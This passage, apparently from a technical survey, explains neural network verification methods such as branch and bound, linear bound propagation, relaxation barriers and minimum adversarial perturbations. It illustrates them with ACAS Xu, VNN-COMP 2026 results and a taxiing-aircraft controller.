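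A verifier can instead split on an unstable ReLU. One branch assumes the unit is active and the other assumes it is inactive, so the unit is linear in both and contributes no error. A MILP solver does the same when it branches on a unit's binary variable. In the example, splitting on the first unit proves the property but splitting on the second gains nothing, just as when branching on their binary variables, so the verifier again needs a good rule for choosing the unit.

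With n unstable units, this search has at most 2ⁿ final branches, regardless of the number of inputs, and a linear program solves each one exactly. The method is therefore complete, even for a property with no margin. It suits image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs but often few unstable units if the permitted change to each pixel is small. Splitting the input suits controllers with few inputs, where halving the input box narrows the range of every unit at once.

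Current tools follow this division. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports on the field's annual competition and includes each team's description of its tool. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger networks. CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, propagates zonotopes as ZoPE does but splits inputs and units at the same time.

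### Linear bound propagation

A search that splits ReLUs may need bounds for many thousands of branches, and solving a linear program for each would be slow. Most leading verifiers use linear bound propagation instead. They give every unstable ReLU a linear upper bound and a linear lower bound, then work backwards from the output, replacing each unstable ReLU with one of its two bounds until they have a bound on the output that depends only on the network's input.

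The sign of a unit's coefficient determines which line to use. In the example f = z₁ − z₂, so an upper bound on f needs the upper line for z₁, which is 0.75x + 0.75. For z₂ it needs a lower line, and any line α(2x − 0.5) with α between 0 and 1 is valid. Together they give

f ≤ (0.75 − 2α)x + 0.75 + 0.5α.

A linear function over a box always reaches its maximum at a corner, so the maximum is easy to compute. The bound on [−1, 1] is 1.5 with α = 0 and 2.5 with α = 1, while α = 3/8, the multiplier in the earlier hand check, again gives 0.9375. DeepZ always gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, which is the best choice here. CROWN picks each slope by a rule, and its successor α-CROWN improves the slopes by gradient steps. Every choice of slopes gives a sound bound, so the optimisation can stop at any time. The whole calculation consists of matrix products, which graphics processors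 (GPUs) compute quickly and for many branches in parallel.

### The convex relaxation barrier

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, put the existing methods of this kind into a single framework and found a limit on how good all their bounds can be, however well we choose the lines. For ReLU networks, the limit is the optimum of the linear program in which every unit has its triangle relaxation. Linear bound propagation finds a feasible solution of the dual of this program (the equivalent problem of finding the best multipliers for its constraints), so it can approach the limit but never pass it. Salman and colleagues also proved that taking the dual of the original problem, with its exact ReLUs, leads to the same limit, although other researchers had hoped it would do better.

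The team then measured how much the limit matters. They computed the best triangle bound for every hidden unit and then for the output, using a cluster of 1,000 processor nodes and more than 22 years of processor time. They used these bounds to study the robust error, the share of test images that a network misclassifies either as given or after some permitted change. The table shows three networks that classify handwritten digits, each with two hidden layers of 100 units. An attack gives a lower bound on the robust error, and a proof of robustness for the remaining images gives an upper bound. The MILP solver ran for up to an hour per image.

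| How the team trained the network | Largest change per pixel | Found by attack | Range left by the MILP solver | Upper bound, best triangle relaxation | Upper bound, fast linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| normally | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| on adversarial examples | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| to have tight linear bounds | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% (exact) | 17.2% | 18.3% |

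In the first two rows, solving the relaxation to optimality improves on the fast method by about ten percentage points but still leaves a wide gap. Part of that gap may exist because the attack misses some failures. But the MILP solver proved an upper bound of 34.4 per cent for the second network, so at least 27 points of the 61.6 come from the relaxation. The barrier hardly matters for the third network, because training had already moved its weights towards values that make the linear bounds tight. The barrier therefore matters more to someone who has to verify a given network than to someone who can choose how to train it.

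Salman and colleagues also compared estimates of the smallest change that causes an error. For networks trained normally or on adversarial examples, the distances certified by the best relaxation on ten images of digits were 1.5 to 5 times smaller than those found by the attack. This sample is small, but experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, gave factors between 1.5 and 2.

### Joint relaxations and cutting planes

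The barrier applies to methods that relax each unit separately, given only the range of its input. A relaxation that treats several units together can pass it. In the example, both units depend on x, and every true combination of x, z₁ and z₂ satisfies

z₁ ≤ 0.6(x + 1) + 0.2z₂.

This requires z₁ ≤ 0.75 at x = 0.25 and z₂ = 0, where the triangle relaxation has its maximum. Adding the inequality to the two triangles lowers the bound on f from 0.9375 to 0.75, which proves the property without splitting. Multi-neuron methods find such inequalities by approximating the smallest convex set around a small group of units. The extended formulation of Anderson and colleagues is also not limited by the barrier, because it uses the range of each of a unit's inputs, not just the range of their sum.

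A cutting plane is an inequality that removes false solutions from a relaxation while keeping every true one. The difficulty is to find useful cutting planes among the enormous number that are valid, and to use them without returning to a slow linear-program solver. α,β-CROWN includes two methods for this. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to linear bound propagation, and BICCOS derives them from the search. Once the search has ruled out a violation for some combination of active and inactive units, a single inequality can exclude that combination from every other branch. In the example, no input makes the second unit active and the first inactive, so the corresponding inequality is δ₂ ≤ δ₁, where δ₁ and δ₂ are the two binary variables. This inequality is valid but does not lower the bound on f.

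### Using the constraints that the search produces

Every split on a ReLU also restricts the input. If the first unit of the example is active, then x ≥ −0.5. A verifier could use this to recompute the range of every other unit, but repeating that for each branch is expensive, so implementations have usually kept the ranges computed at the start of the search. This can waste a split. Suppose we fix the first unit as active but keep the old range [−2.5, 1.5] for the second unit's input, with DeepZ's slope of 3/8. The bound becomes 0.25x + 0.6875, whose maximum on [−1, 1] is 0.9375, exactly as before. If we first shrink the input to [−0.5, 1], the range becomes [−1.5, 1.5], the slope becomes 1/2 and the bound falls to 0.75. (Optimising the slope would have the same effect here, but in a deep network narrower ranges help at every later layer.)

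*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) makes this step fast enough to repeat throughout the search. Its faster method, relaxed clipping, shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every input a constraint allows. It then recalculates each unit's range from linear bounds already in memory. For a network with three hidden layers and around a thousand unstable units, this took 0.3 seconds per branch, compared with 10 seconds to propagate the bounds from scratch.

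The same idea can discard inputs that the verifier has already proved safe. On [0, 1], the linear bound for the example is f ≤ 0.875 − 0.5x, which is at most 0.8 wherever x ≥ 0.15, so only [0, 0.15] is left to check. The second unit is inactive there, so f is at most 0.65, which completes the proof without the second split in the table.

Complete clipping improves a unit's range directly, without first replacing the allowed region with a box. Suppose aᵀx + c is a linear lower bound on the unit's input, gᵀx + h ≤ 0 is the constraint, and the box has centre x̂ and half-widths εⱼ. The smallest value of the bound that the constraint allows is

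max over β ≥ 0 of (a + βg)ᵀx̂ − Σⱼ|aⱼ + βgⱼ|εⱼ + c + βh.

The expression is concave and piecewise linear in its only unknown, β, so sorting its breakpoints gives the exact answer. With several constraints, the algorithm adjusts one multiplier at a time. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, this method took 0.0028 seconds per round, compared with 2.47 for the commercial solver Gurobi when stopped after ten iterations, with nearly the same accuracy. In the most favourable cases, clipping reduced the number of branches by 96 per cent. Clipping is now part of α,β-CROWN.

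### What verifiers could solve in 2026

α,β-CROWN won VNN-COMP in 2025 and again in July 2026. In the 2026 competition, thirteen tools ran on machines of equal cost, with a time limit for each instance (one network with one property). A correct answer earned 10 points and an incorrect one lost 150, and each of the 24 benchmarks in the main track counted for up to 100 points in the total. α,β-CROWN scored 2,344, followed by Vibecheck with 2,279, PyRAT with 1,814 and NeuralSAT with 1,726. Ladner and colleagues conclude that the best tools, as in the previous year, combine linear bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

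Vibecheck is new; its developers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The competition counted none of its answers as incorrect. This is encouraging but limited evidence that the answers were all correct, because the competition usually detects a false proof only if another tool finds a counterexample.

ACAS Xu no longer separates the best verifiers. The benchmark has 186 instances, and the property holds in 139 of them and fails in the other 47. α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT each solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45. When researchers introduced these properties in 2017, verifying some of them took days, and some runs never finished.

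Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote one entry, SuperSimple, as a baseline. It runs an attack and then α-CROWN, with no branching or cutting planes, so its results help to show what the search adds to the relaxation. SuperSimple proved 54 of the 139 true ACAS Xu properties. Over the whole main track it proved 544 properties, compared with 1,982 for α,β-CROWN. On MalBeWare, a set of malware classifiers, SuperSimple proved 120 and α,β-CROWN 121. On two CIFAR-100 image classifiers the counts were 0 and 127, but the benchmark's creators had removed the images that plain CROWN could verify. SuperSimple also ran without a GPU, so the search does not explain the entire difference.

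The largest network in the main track was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters and 150,528 inputs. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties, with time limits averaging 20 minutes per property. Some of these properties allow only one pixel to change, which leaves most units stable, so parameter count is a poor guide to difficulty. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, which also contain operations other than ReLU, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200, but this result needs independent confirmation. The benchmark's creators had removed most instances with known counterexamples and warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers, and the competition counted ten of ACT's answers on other benchmarks as incorrect.

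Kaulen also contributed a benchmark of hard cases from six convolutional networks trained to be provably robust. He chose the cases by running α,β-CROWN on 10,000 images per network with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. It left between 1 and 7 per cent of images undecided for five of the networks and 14 per cent for the sixth, a wider network for CIFAR-10. On the benchmark itself, α,β-CROWN solved 38 of the 60 instances, more than any other tool.

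## Minimising a function of the output over a convex input set

The most direct of the formulations is

minimise g(f(x)) subject to x in X,

where f is a ReLU network, X is a convex set of inputs and g is a convex function of the output. A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Linear functions, the distance from a fixed point and the largest of several linear functions are all convex, and between them they can express a wide range of safety properties.

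### Why the problem is not convex

Even when g is convex, g(f(x)) is usually not a convex function of x, so a gradient method may stop at a local minimum that is not global. Suppose we want to know how close the output of the example network can come to 0.5, so we minimise g(y) = |y − 0.5|. The output is 0.5 at x = 0 and x = 0.5, so the objective is 0 at both. A convex function could not rise above 0 between them, but at x = 0.25 the output is 0.75 and the objective is 0.25.

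*An efficient nonconvex reformulation of stagewise convex optimization problems* (Bunel, Hinder and colleagues, 2020) treats the value of every unit as a variable and minimises a convex objective subject to one equation per unit, z = ReLU(s). These equations are the only non-convex part of the problem. For example, the points (s, z) = (−1, 0) and (1, 1) both satisfy the equation, but their midpoint (0, 0.5) does not. A relaxation replaces each equation with a convex lower bound and a concave upper bound on z, so the region between them is convex.

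The convexity of g becomes useful at this point. Over any part of the input set, zonotope propagation encloses the outputs in a set of points c + Ge, where G has the generators as its columns. The problem

minimise g(c + Ge) subject to −1 ≤ eᵢ ≤ 1 for every i

is a convex program, so a standard solver can find its global minimum. That minimum is a lower bound on g(f(x)) over the part, which is all that branch and bound needs. If g were an arbitrary non-convex function, computing each bound could itself be a hard global optimisation problem.

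Tighter relaxations have constraints that link each layer to the one before, and these slow down general-purpose solvers. Bunel and colleagues remove the links by writing each unit's value as (1 − θ) times its lower limit plus θ times its upper limit, with θ between 0 and 1. A forward pass then computes every unit from x and the θs, and gradient descent only has to keep x in X and each θ in its range. The new problem is not convex, but it has the same global minimum. If the limits are smooth functions, gradient descent provably reaches that minimum, after a modification for units whose two limits coincide. The method also computes a valid lower bound as it runs. This is necessary for verification because stopping the minimisation early gives a value above the relaxation's minimum, which is not a safe bound.

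### Linear objectives

If g(y) = aᵀy + b, the formula that ZoPE uses for a linear maximum replaces the solver, and a similar formula gives the minimum. To derive both, we substitute y = c + Ge:

aᵀy + b = aᵀc + b + Σᵢ(gᵢᵀa)eᵢ,

where gᵢ is the i-th generator. Each eᵢ appears in one term only and varies independently of the others, so we can minimise the terms one at a time. The best choice is eᵢ = −1 if gᵢᵀa is positive and eᵢ = 1 if it is negative, and either way the term becomes −|gᵢᵀa|. Writing ‖·‖₁ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries, we get

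minimum = cᵀa − ‖Gᵀa‖₁ + b,
maximum = cᵀa + ‖Gᵀa‖₁ + b.

For the example network on [−1, 1], the zonotope found earlier has a maximum of 0.9375. Its minimum is 0.28125 − (0.1875 + 0.46875) = −0.375, whereas f itself never falls below 0. (In the ZoPE paper, Strong and colleagues print the formula for the minimum with a plus sign, which is a misprint. A verifier that used it would take 0.9375 as a lower bound and accept the false claim that f never falls below 0.9.)

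Questions about how hard a controller can act are often linear. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, study the taxiing aircraft from ZoPE's second experiment, whose camera is on its wing. A network estimates the aircraft's sideways distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, and a fixed rule turns these estimates into a steering angle,

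φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Minimising φ over a set of inputs gives the sharpest turn in one direction, and minimising −φ gives the sharpest turn in the other.

Some non-linear objectives become linear if we add layers to the network. The absolute value |y| equals ReLU(y) + ReLU(−y), and the larger of two outputs is ReLU(y₁ − y₂) + y₂, so ReLU layers can compute both exactly. Strong and colleagues suggest using layers to approximate an objective such as y². The result is then the optimum of the approximation, so a proof about y² also needs a bound on the approximation error.

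### Staying inside a polytope and staying out of one

Suppose the output must stay inside a polytope with faces aᵢᵀy ≤ bᵢ. The property holds if the maximum of the violation v(y) = maxᵢ(aᵢᵀy − bᵢ) is at most zero. Maximising v means minimising −v, which is concave, so this property does not fit the formulation above. The maximum over a zonotope is still easy to compute because the order of the two maximisations does not matter. The linear formula gives the maximum for each face, and the largest of these is the maximum of v.

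Other properties require the output to stay out of a polytope of unsafe outputs. An output is unsafe only if it satisfies every inequality at once, so v(y) ≤ 0 now describes the failures, and we need the minimum of v to be above zero. This v is convex, but we can't treat its faces separately. Suppose the example network returned its two hidden values, z₁ = ReLU(x + 0.5) and z₂ = ReLU(2x − 0.5), and an output were unsafe if z₁ ≤ 0.5 and z₂ ≥ 0.5. The first inequality holds for x ≤ 0 and the second for x ≥ 0.5. Each is possible, so looking at them one at a time proves nothing, although no input satisfies both. The minimum of

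v = max(z₁ − 0.5, 0.5 − z₂)

is 1/3, at x = 1/3, which proves that the output never reaches the unsafe set.

Over a zonotope, the same minimisation is a linear program. We add a variable t, require aᵢᵀy − bᵢ ≤ t for every face and minimise t. We could instead minimise the distance from the output to the polytope, which is also convex and is positive exactly when the output is outside the polytope. In the example, the Euclidean distance is smallest at x = 0.4, where it is about 0.45. Either objective is enough to determine whether the property holds, but they give different inputs as the closest to failing. Liu and colleagues treat a polytope as including its boundary, so an output that only touches the unsafe set counts as a failure.

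### The margin of a classifier

For local robustness, the natural objective is the margin yₜ − yⱼ, the score of the correct class t minus that of a rival j. The margin is linear in the outputs, so a verifier can minimise it for each rival, and the classifier is robust on X if all the minima are positive. A network that recognises ten digits has nine margins per image. A common choice for X is a box, in which every pixel may change by up to ε, because its constraints are linear.

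The verifier should bound the difference of the two scores directly. Let z₁ and z₂ from the example be the scores of two classes, so that f = z₁ − z₂ is the margin, and take all inputs within 0.65 of x₀ = 0.25. On this interval, z₁ is at least 0.1 and z₂ is at most 1.3, so bounding each score separately gives a margin of at least −1.2, which proves nothing. The zonotope gives

z₁ = 0.75 + 0.65e₁,
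z₂ = 0.325 + 0.65e₁ + 0.325e₂,
z₁ − z₂ = 0.425 − 0.325e₂.

The dependence on e₁ cancels, and the smallest possible margin is 0.1. This bound is exact, since f is 0.1 at both ends of the interval.

### What the ACAS Xu properties mean

ACAS Xu is a system that advises an unmanned aircraft how to avoid another aircraft, the intruder. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, then trained 45 networks to replace it, which together take less than three megabytes. According to *Reluplex* (2017), the paper that introduced the benchmark's properties, each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the aircraft's own, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation determine which network the system uses. The outputs are scores for five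 pieces of advice: "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn. The system gives the advice with the lowest score.

In the table, C is the score for "clear of conflict" and yⱼ is the score for turn j. Speeds are in feet per second.

| Property | Encounter | Requirement | Number to compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | intruder at least 55,948 feet (17 km) away, at a speed of at most 60; own speed at least 1,145 | C is at most 1,500 | maximum of C − 1,500, which must not be positive |
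| 2 | as in property 1 | C is not the highest score | minimum of maxⱼ(yⱼ − C), which must be positive |
| 3 | intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching at 960 or more; own speed at least 980 | C is not the lowest score | minimum of maxⱼ(C − yⱼ), which must be positive |
| 4 | same position, but intruder flying the same way at 700 to 800; own speed at least 1,000 | C is not the lowest score | as in property 3 |

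In properties 2, 3 and 4, the unsafe outputs form a polytope. The slides *Geometric Path Enumeration Methods for Verifying ReLU Neural Networks* define the unsafe outputs for property 3 by four linear inequalities, C ≤ yⱼ for each of the four turns.

In practice, properties 1 and 2 mean that the network must not rate "clear of conflict" as bad advice when the intruder is slow and very distant. In property 3, the aircraft are closing at about 1,940 feet per second or more, so they would meet in less than a second unless they were at different heights. In property 4, the aircraft is catching up with a slower one and would reach it within nine seconds. The network must advise a turn in both cases. Properties 3 and 4 exclude the three networks used when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and vertical separation will last another 60 seconds or more, presumably because no turn is needed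 then.

*Reluplex* proved properties 3 and 4 for all 42 networks tested, and property 1 for 41 of 45, timing out on the other four. Property 2 failed on 35 of 36 networks, but *Reluplex* later judged this acceptable because the networks strongly prefer to repeat their previous advice, and property 2 was tested only on networks whose previous advice was a turn. The verifier's result was correct, but the property did not capture what the designers wanted. Another failure did reveal a fault. With a large vertical separation and a weak left turn as the previous advice, one network could advise something other than continuing that turn or "clear of conflict". Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy with the original table, and *Reluplex* reports a plan to retrain the network.

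An optimiser cannot distinguish these two cases because it only computes the extreme value of the g it is given. A property can also hold and still permit dangerous behaviour. Property 3 allows any of the four turns, including one that makes a collision more likely. Property 5 from the same paper is stricter because it requires a strong right turn when a nearby intruder approaches from the left, but the team tested it on only one network.

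The answer also does not apply to inputs outside X. For example, a proof of property 3 does not cover an intruder 1,900 feet away. The example network is never negative on [−1, 1], but f(1.1) = −0.1.

In 2020, Strong and colleagues also used the four encounters to measure how badly the networks could err. For each network and encounter, they maximised the expected advice's score minus the score of a chosen wrong one. A positive maximum means that the network ranks the wrong advice above the expected advice for some input, and its size is the largest margin between the two scores. Their own optimiser finished 97 of the 180 problems within two hours each, more than either exact solver they compared it with. Current verifiers are fast on the yes/no benchmark, but this does not show that they could compute all these maxima.

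### The distance to a network's range

The range of a network is the set of outputs it can produce. To find the member of the range closest to a given output y₀, we solve

minimise ‖f(x) − y₀‖ subject to x in X.

The optimum is zero exactly when the network can produce y₀. The example network cannot produce 1, since its maximum output is 0.75. The upper bounds from the earlier search show that the distance to 1 is at least 0.25 on [0, 0.5] and at least 0.5 on [−1, 0] and [0.5, 1]. The distance is exactly 0.25 at x = 0.25, so the minimum distance is 0.25.

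This calculation is most useful for image generators. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator, which turns a few numbers into an image, and a discriminator, which learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to fool it. The smallest distance between a real image y₀ and the generator's outputs over the input set shows how well the generator covers y₀. A gradient search could also look for a close match, but if it found none, one might still exist that the search had missed. A proven lower bound on the distance rules out any match closer than the bound.

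Katz and colleagues built a generator for the taxiing aircraft's camera images, which they had cropped and reduced to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The generator takes p, θ and two more numbers for details such as which part of the dashed centreline is visible. They first trained a convolutional GAN on 10,000 flight simulator images from along 200 metres of one runway. Most verification tools could not handle the convolutional generator, so they trained a plain ReLU network with four hidden layers of 256 units to replace it. They trained one version to copy the convolutional generator's images, with a small extra reward for fooling the discriminator, and another only to fool the discriminator.

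The team then computed the Euclidean distance from each training image to the nearest image the new generator could produce. They defined recall as the fraction of training images for which this distance was at most r, and plotted it against r. The version that copied images did better, with smaller and less varied distances. Even in its worst match, the runway's edge line was only at a slightly different angle. The other version seemed to produce only views between the centreline dashes, a common failure called mode collapse, and its worst match lacked large parts of a dash.

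Recall does not detect generated images that resemble no real image. The copying version often produced such images when either of its two extra inputs was near −1 or 1, the ends of its range. The team therefore restricted both inputs to [−0.8, 0.8], which removed those images from X without reducing recall much. Unrealistic images in X do not make a proof unsound, but they can make a true property impossible to prove, because the controller may behave badly on images that it would never receive.

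The result also depends on the norm. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute differences between pixels, the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest difference, and the ℓ₂ norm is the Euclidean distance. Strong and colleagues note that minimising over a zonotope gives a linear program for the first two and a quadratic program for the third. The norms can also rank mismatches differently. Changing one pixel from white to black gives a distance of 1 in all three. Spreading a Euclidean distance of 1 evenly over the 128 pixels changes each by 0.088, so the ℓ∞ distance falls to 0.088 and the ℓ₁ distance rises to 11.3. The single wrong pixel is therefore the worse match under ℓ∞, the better match under ℓ₁, and an equal match under ℓ₂. None of the norms measures whether the difference would affect the controller.

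### Keeping a taxiing aircraft on the runway

Katz and colleagues connected the generator's output to the network that estimates p and θ from an image. Because the combined network has only four inputs, they could divide the range of positions and headings into 128 × 128 = 16,384 cells. For each cell, they computed the minimum and maximum steering angle φ over all states in the cell and all allowed values of the two extra inputs.

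These limits show where the aircraft can go next. In one time step Δt, at speed v and with a distance L between the front and back wheels, its state changes according to

p ← p + vΔt sin θ,
θ ← θ + (v/L)Δt tan φ.

Putting the extreme values of p, θ and φ for a cell into these equations gives a box that contains every possible next state. The team marked every cell that the box overlaps as reachable. A cell is safe if no sequence of these steps leads from it off the runway. The method overestimates which states are reachable, because it allows any steering angle in the computed range from any state in the cell. It can therefore prove a cell safe, but a cell that fails the test may also be safe.

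The runway extends 10 metres on either side of the centreline. The analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position if the initial heading error is reasonably small. The undecided cells on the runway were those near an edge with the aircraft pointing outwards, where it probably has no time to turn back. If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, the controller brings it close to the centreline within 16 seconds and keeps it there.

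This is a strong result for a controller that works from images, but it covers only images that the generator can produce. The training images came from a simulator, and the team left other weather conditions and times of day to later work. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) notes that no established method can describe the full range of images a real system might encounter, which is why researchers use a generator as a substitute. High recall makes the substitute more plausible but does not extend the proof to real images, because the controller may respond differently to two images a small distance apart. To cover real images near the generated ones, a verifier would also have to allow a bounded perturbation of the image between the generator and the controller.

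## Finding the smallest input change that causes a failure

In the problems above, we choose a set of inputs and look for the worst output. We can also exchange the objective and the constraint, so that we choose which outputs count as failures and look for the nearest input that produces one:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) in F and x in D.

Here x₀ is an input that the network handles correctly, F is the set of failures, and D is the set of valid inputs, such as images whose pixels all lie between 0 and 1. The difference between the solution and x₀ is called a minimum adversarial perturbation. Its size, r\*, is the network's robustness radius at x₀, because no valid input less than r\* away from x₀ causes a failure.

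In the example network, suppose x₀ = −0.25, where f is 0.25, and any output of at least 0.6 is a failure. With only the first unit active, f(x) = x + 0.5, so the failures start at x = 0.1. With both units active, f(x) = 1 − x, so they end at x = 0.4. The failure nearest to x₀ is at x = 0.1, a distance of r\* = 0.35.

For a classifier, F is usually a union of polytopes, one for each wrong class, in which that class scores at least as high as the correct one. In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) solve one MILP for each wrong class and take the smallest answer as r\*. A network that recognises ten digits needs nine MILPs per image. Solving for a single wrong class gives only an upper bound on r\*, since another class may be nearer.

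### Measuring the change

The network and the failure set already have exact linear constraints, with one binary variable per unstable unit, so only the distance is new. For the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any input, we add one variable t and

minimise t subject to −t ≤ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ ≤ t for every i.

At the optimum, t equals the largest change, because otherwise we could lower it.

The ℓ₁ norm, the sum of all the changes, needs a variable dᵢ for each input, with dᵢ ≥ xᵢ − x₀ᵢ and dᵢ ≥ x₀ᵢ − xᵢ, and the objective is Σdᵢ. The formulation that Yuan and colleagues found with a language model instead splits each change into an increase and a decrease:

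xᵢ = x₀ᵢ + dᵢ⁺ − dᵢ⁻, with 0 ≤ dᵢ⁺ ≤ 1 − x₀ᵢ and 0 ≤ dᵢ⁻ ≤ x₀ᵢ.

The objective is then Σ(dᵢ⁺ + dᵢ⁻). An optimum never has both parts positive for the same input, since subtracting the smaller from both would leave x unchanged and reduce the sum. The limits on the two parts also keep each pixel between 0 and 1.

The ℓ₂ distance between x and x₀ is the square root of Σ(xᵢ − x₀ᵢ)². Dropping the root doesn't change which input is nearest, so we can minimise the sum of squares, which is a quadratic objective. If the activation pattern is fixed, the problem is a convex quadratic program, which a solver can handle in polynomial time. It becomes a mixed-integer quadratic program when binary variables represent the activation pattern.

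### How this differs from checking a fixed radius

Most robustness checks, including that of Xu and colleagues, fix a radius ε in advance and minimise the classifier's margin within it. In the example, the margin is 0.6 − f(x). Its minimum is 0.05 within a radius of 0.3 and −0.05 within 0.4, so the property holds at 0.3 and fails at 0.4. Finding r\* = 0.35 removes the need to check each radius separately, because the property holds at every radius below r\* and fails at every radius above it.

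But r\* doesn't measure how serious the failures are. The example network's output reaches 0.75 within 0.5 of x₀, which only the fixed-radius problem would reveal. A fixed radius is the natural choice if engineers know how large a sensor's error can be, while r\* is more useful if they want to know how much error they can allow.

Finding the minimum usually takes more computation than checking a fixed radius. Without a radius, the bounds on each unit's input must hold over all of D, which is often so large that nearly every unit is unstable.

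### Bounding the radius from both sides

Any failure that an attack finds gives an upper bound on r\*. If an attack on the example network starts at x = −0.25 and increases x in steps of 0.15, it first reaches a failure at x = 0.2, so r\* ≤ 0.45. A relaxation gives a lower bound because it admits every true failure along with some false ones. With the triangle relaxation over [−1, 1], z₁ can be as large as 0.75(x + 1), which reaches 0.6 at x = −0.2, so the relaxation proves only that r\* ≥ 0.05.

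The upper bound can be used to tighten the lower bound. Since the nearest failure is at most 0.45 away, we need to search only [−0.7, 0.2]. The second unit is inactive throughout this interval, so the MILP needs one binary variable instead of two. The upper edge of the first unit's triangle becomes z₁ ≤ (7/9)(x + 0.7), which reaches 0.6 at about x = 0.071. The lower bound therefore rises from 0.05 to 0.32.

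Zhu, Wang and colleagues, in *Attack-Guided Efficient Robustness Verification of ReLU Neural Networks*, built a tool called Agrify on this idea in 2021. It runs projected gradient descent to find a failure, bounds the units within that distance and then solves the MILP for the minimum. The team tested it on four digit classifiers with 100 images each, allowing changes of up to 15 of the 255 grey levels. Agrify was between 2.8 and 36 times faster than MIPVerify, which also finds the minimum. (The abstract claims a speed-up of up to 69 times, but no pair of times in the published tables gives a ratio above 36.)

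Venus, a verifier that only checks a fixed radius, was four to eight times faster than Agrify on three of the four networks. On the fourth, which was trained to be robust, Venus took about ten hours and left four images undecided, whereas Agrify took 17 minutes and decided all the images it tried. Venus's counterexamples used the full 15 grey levels, while many of Agrify's were much closer to the original image.

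By default, Agrify searches only for input changes that make the network choose the class with the second-highest score. If it finds none within the limit, a change could still lead to one of the other eight classes, so the result doesn't establish robustness against every error.

Linear bound propagation can also give a lower bound on r\* without any search. Tools such as CROWN look for the largest radius at which their quick bounds prove that no failure exists. Even interval arithmetic is enough on the example network, because at any radius r below 0.35, the second unit is inactive and the first unit's output is at most 0.25 + r, which is less than 0.6.

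### Building the objective into a verifier

To avoid bisection's repeated searches, Strong and colleagues extended Marabou, a verifier that searches over activation patterns, into an optimiser called MarabouOpt.

At each step, Marabou has fixed some units as active or inactive and relaxes the rest. The original verifier uses a linear-program solver to check whether the relaxed problem contains any failure. MarabouOpt also has the solver minimise an objective, here the distance t, which gives a lower bound on the distance to any failure in that branch. It uses these bounds in a branch-and-bound search over the ReLUs. If a solution satisfies every ReLU exactly, it is the branch's true optimum, and the branch needs no further splits.

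The example takes one split. Marabou's relaxation is looser than the triangle because it requires only z ≥ 0, z ≥ s and constant limits on z. It therefore initially allows z₁ = 0.6 at x₀, and the bound is 0. Marabou then splits on the first unit. If the unit is inactive, the output cannot be positive, so that branch contains no failure. If it is active, the linear program returns x = 0.1 with z₂ = 0. This matches the network's true behaviour at 0.1, so r\* = 0.35 and the second unit needs no split.

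### The experiment on 785 queries

Strong and colleagues compared MarabouOpt with MIPVerify and with bisection using the original Marabou. Each query had one processor core and a limit of two hours. There were 425 queries about the smallest failing change and 360 about the largest output:

- 200 queries on digit classifiers with 100 to 800 ReLUs, each looking for the smallest ℓ∞ change that produces a chosen wrong digit, up to 0.05 per pixel.
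- 225 on the 45 ACAS Xu networks, using the encounter and the unsafe outputs from property 2. The objective was how far one chosen input had to move from the centre of its range.
- 180 on three TinyTaxiNet networks with 32 to 128 ReLUs, which estimate an aircraft's position on a taxiway from a small image. The objective was the largest estimated distance from the centreline.
- 180 on the ACAS Xu networks, maximising the lead of a wrong piece of advice over the expected one.

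The table shows how many queries each method solved.

| Queries | Number | MIPVerify | MarabouOpt | Bisection with Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, smallest change | 200 | 61 | 14 | 29 |
| ACAS Xu, smallest change | 225 | 138 | 174 | 123 |
| TinyTaxiNet, largest output | 180 | 180 | 126 | 120 |
| ACAS Xu, largest output | 180 | 90 | 97 | 82 |
| All | 785 | 469 | 411 | 354 |

Of the 522 queries that at least one method solved, MIPVerify alone solved 86, MarabouOpt alone 36 and bisection alone three. For a single query, it would therefore have made sense to run MIPVerify and MarabouOpt in parallel.

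The digit queries were the hardest, and no method solved a third of them. The smallest changes given earlier for two images, 0.001 and 0.048, are for the smallest classifier, which has 100 ReLUs. The smaller change is roughly a quarter of a grey level, so an ordinary 8-bit image cannot store it, and rounding would restore the original. The network does fail on that exact input, but a camera with 256 grey levels could not produce it.

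### Why bisection won on the digits

MarabouOpt beat bisection on three of the four groups, as expected, since it searches once instead of many times. On the ACAS Xu queries about the largest output, it solved 15 more than bisection and averaged about 640 seconds per solved query, compared with 1,310 for bisection, though the two averages cover different sets of queries. On the digits, it solved only half as many queries as bisection. Strong and colleagues call this surprising and leave it for further investigation.

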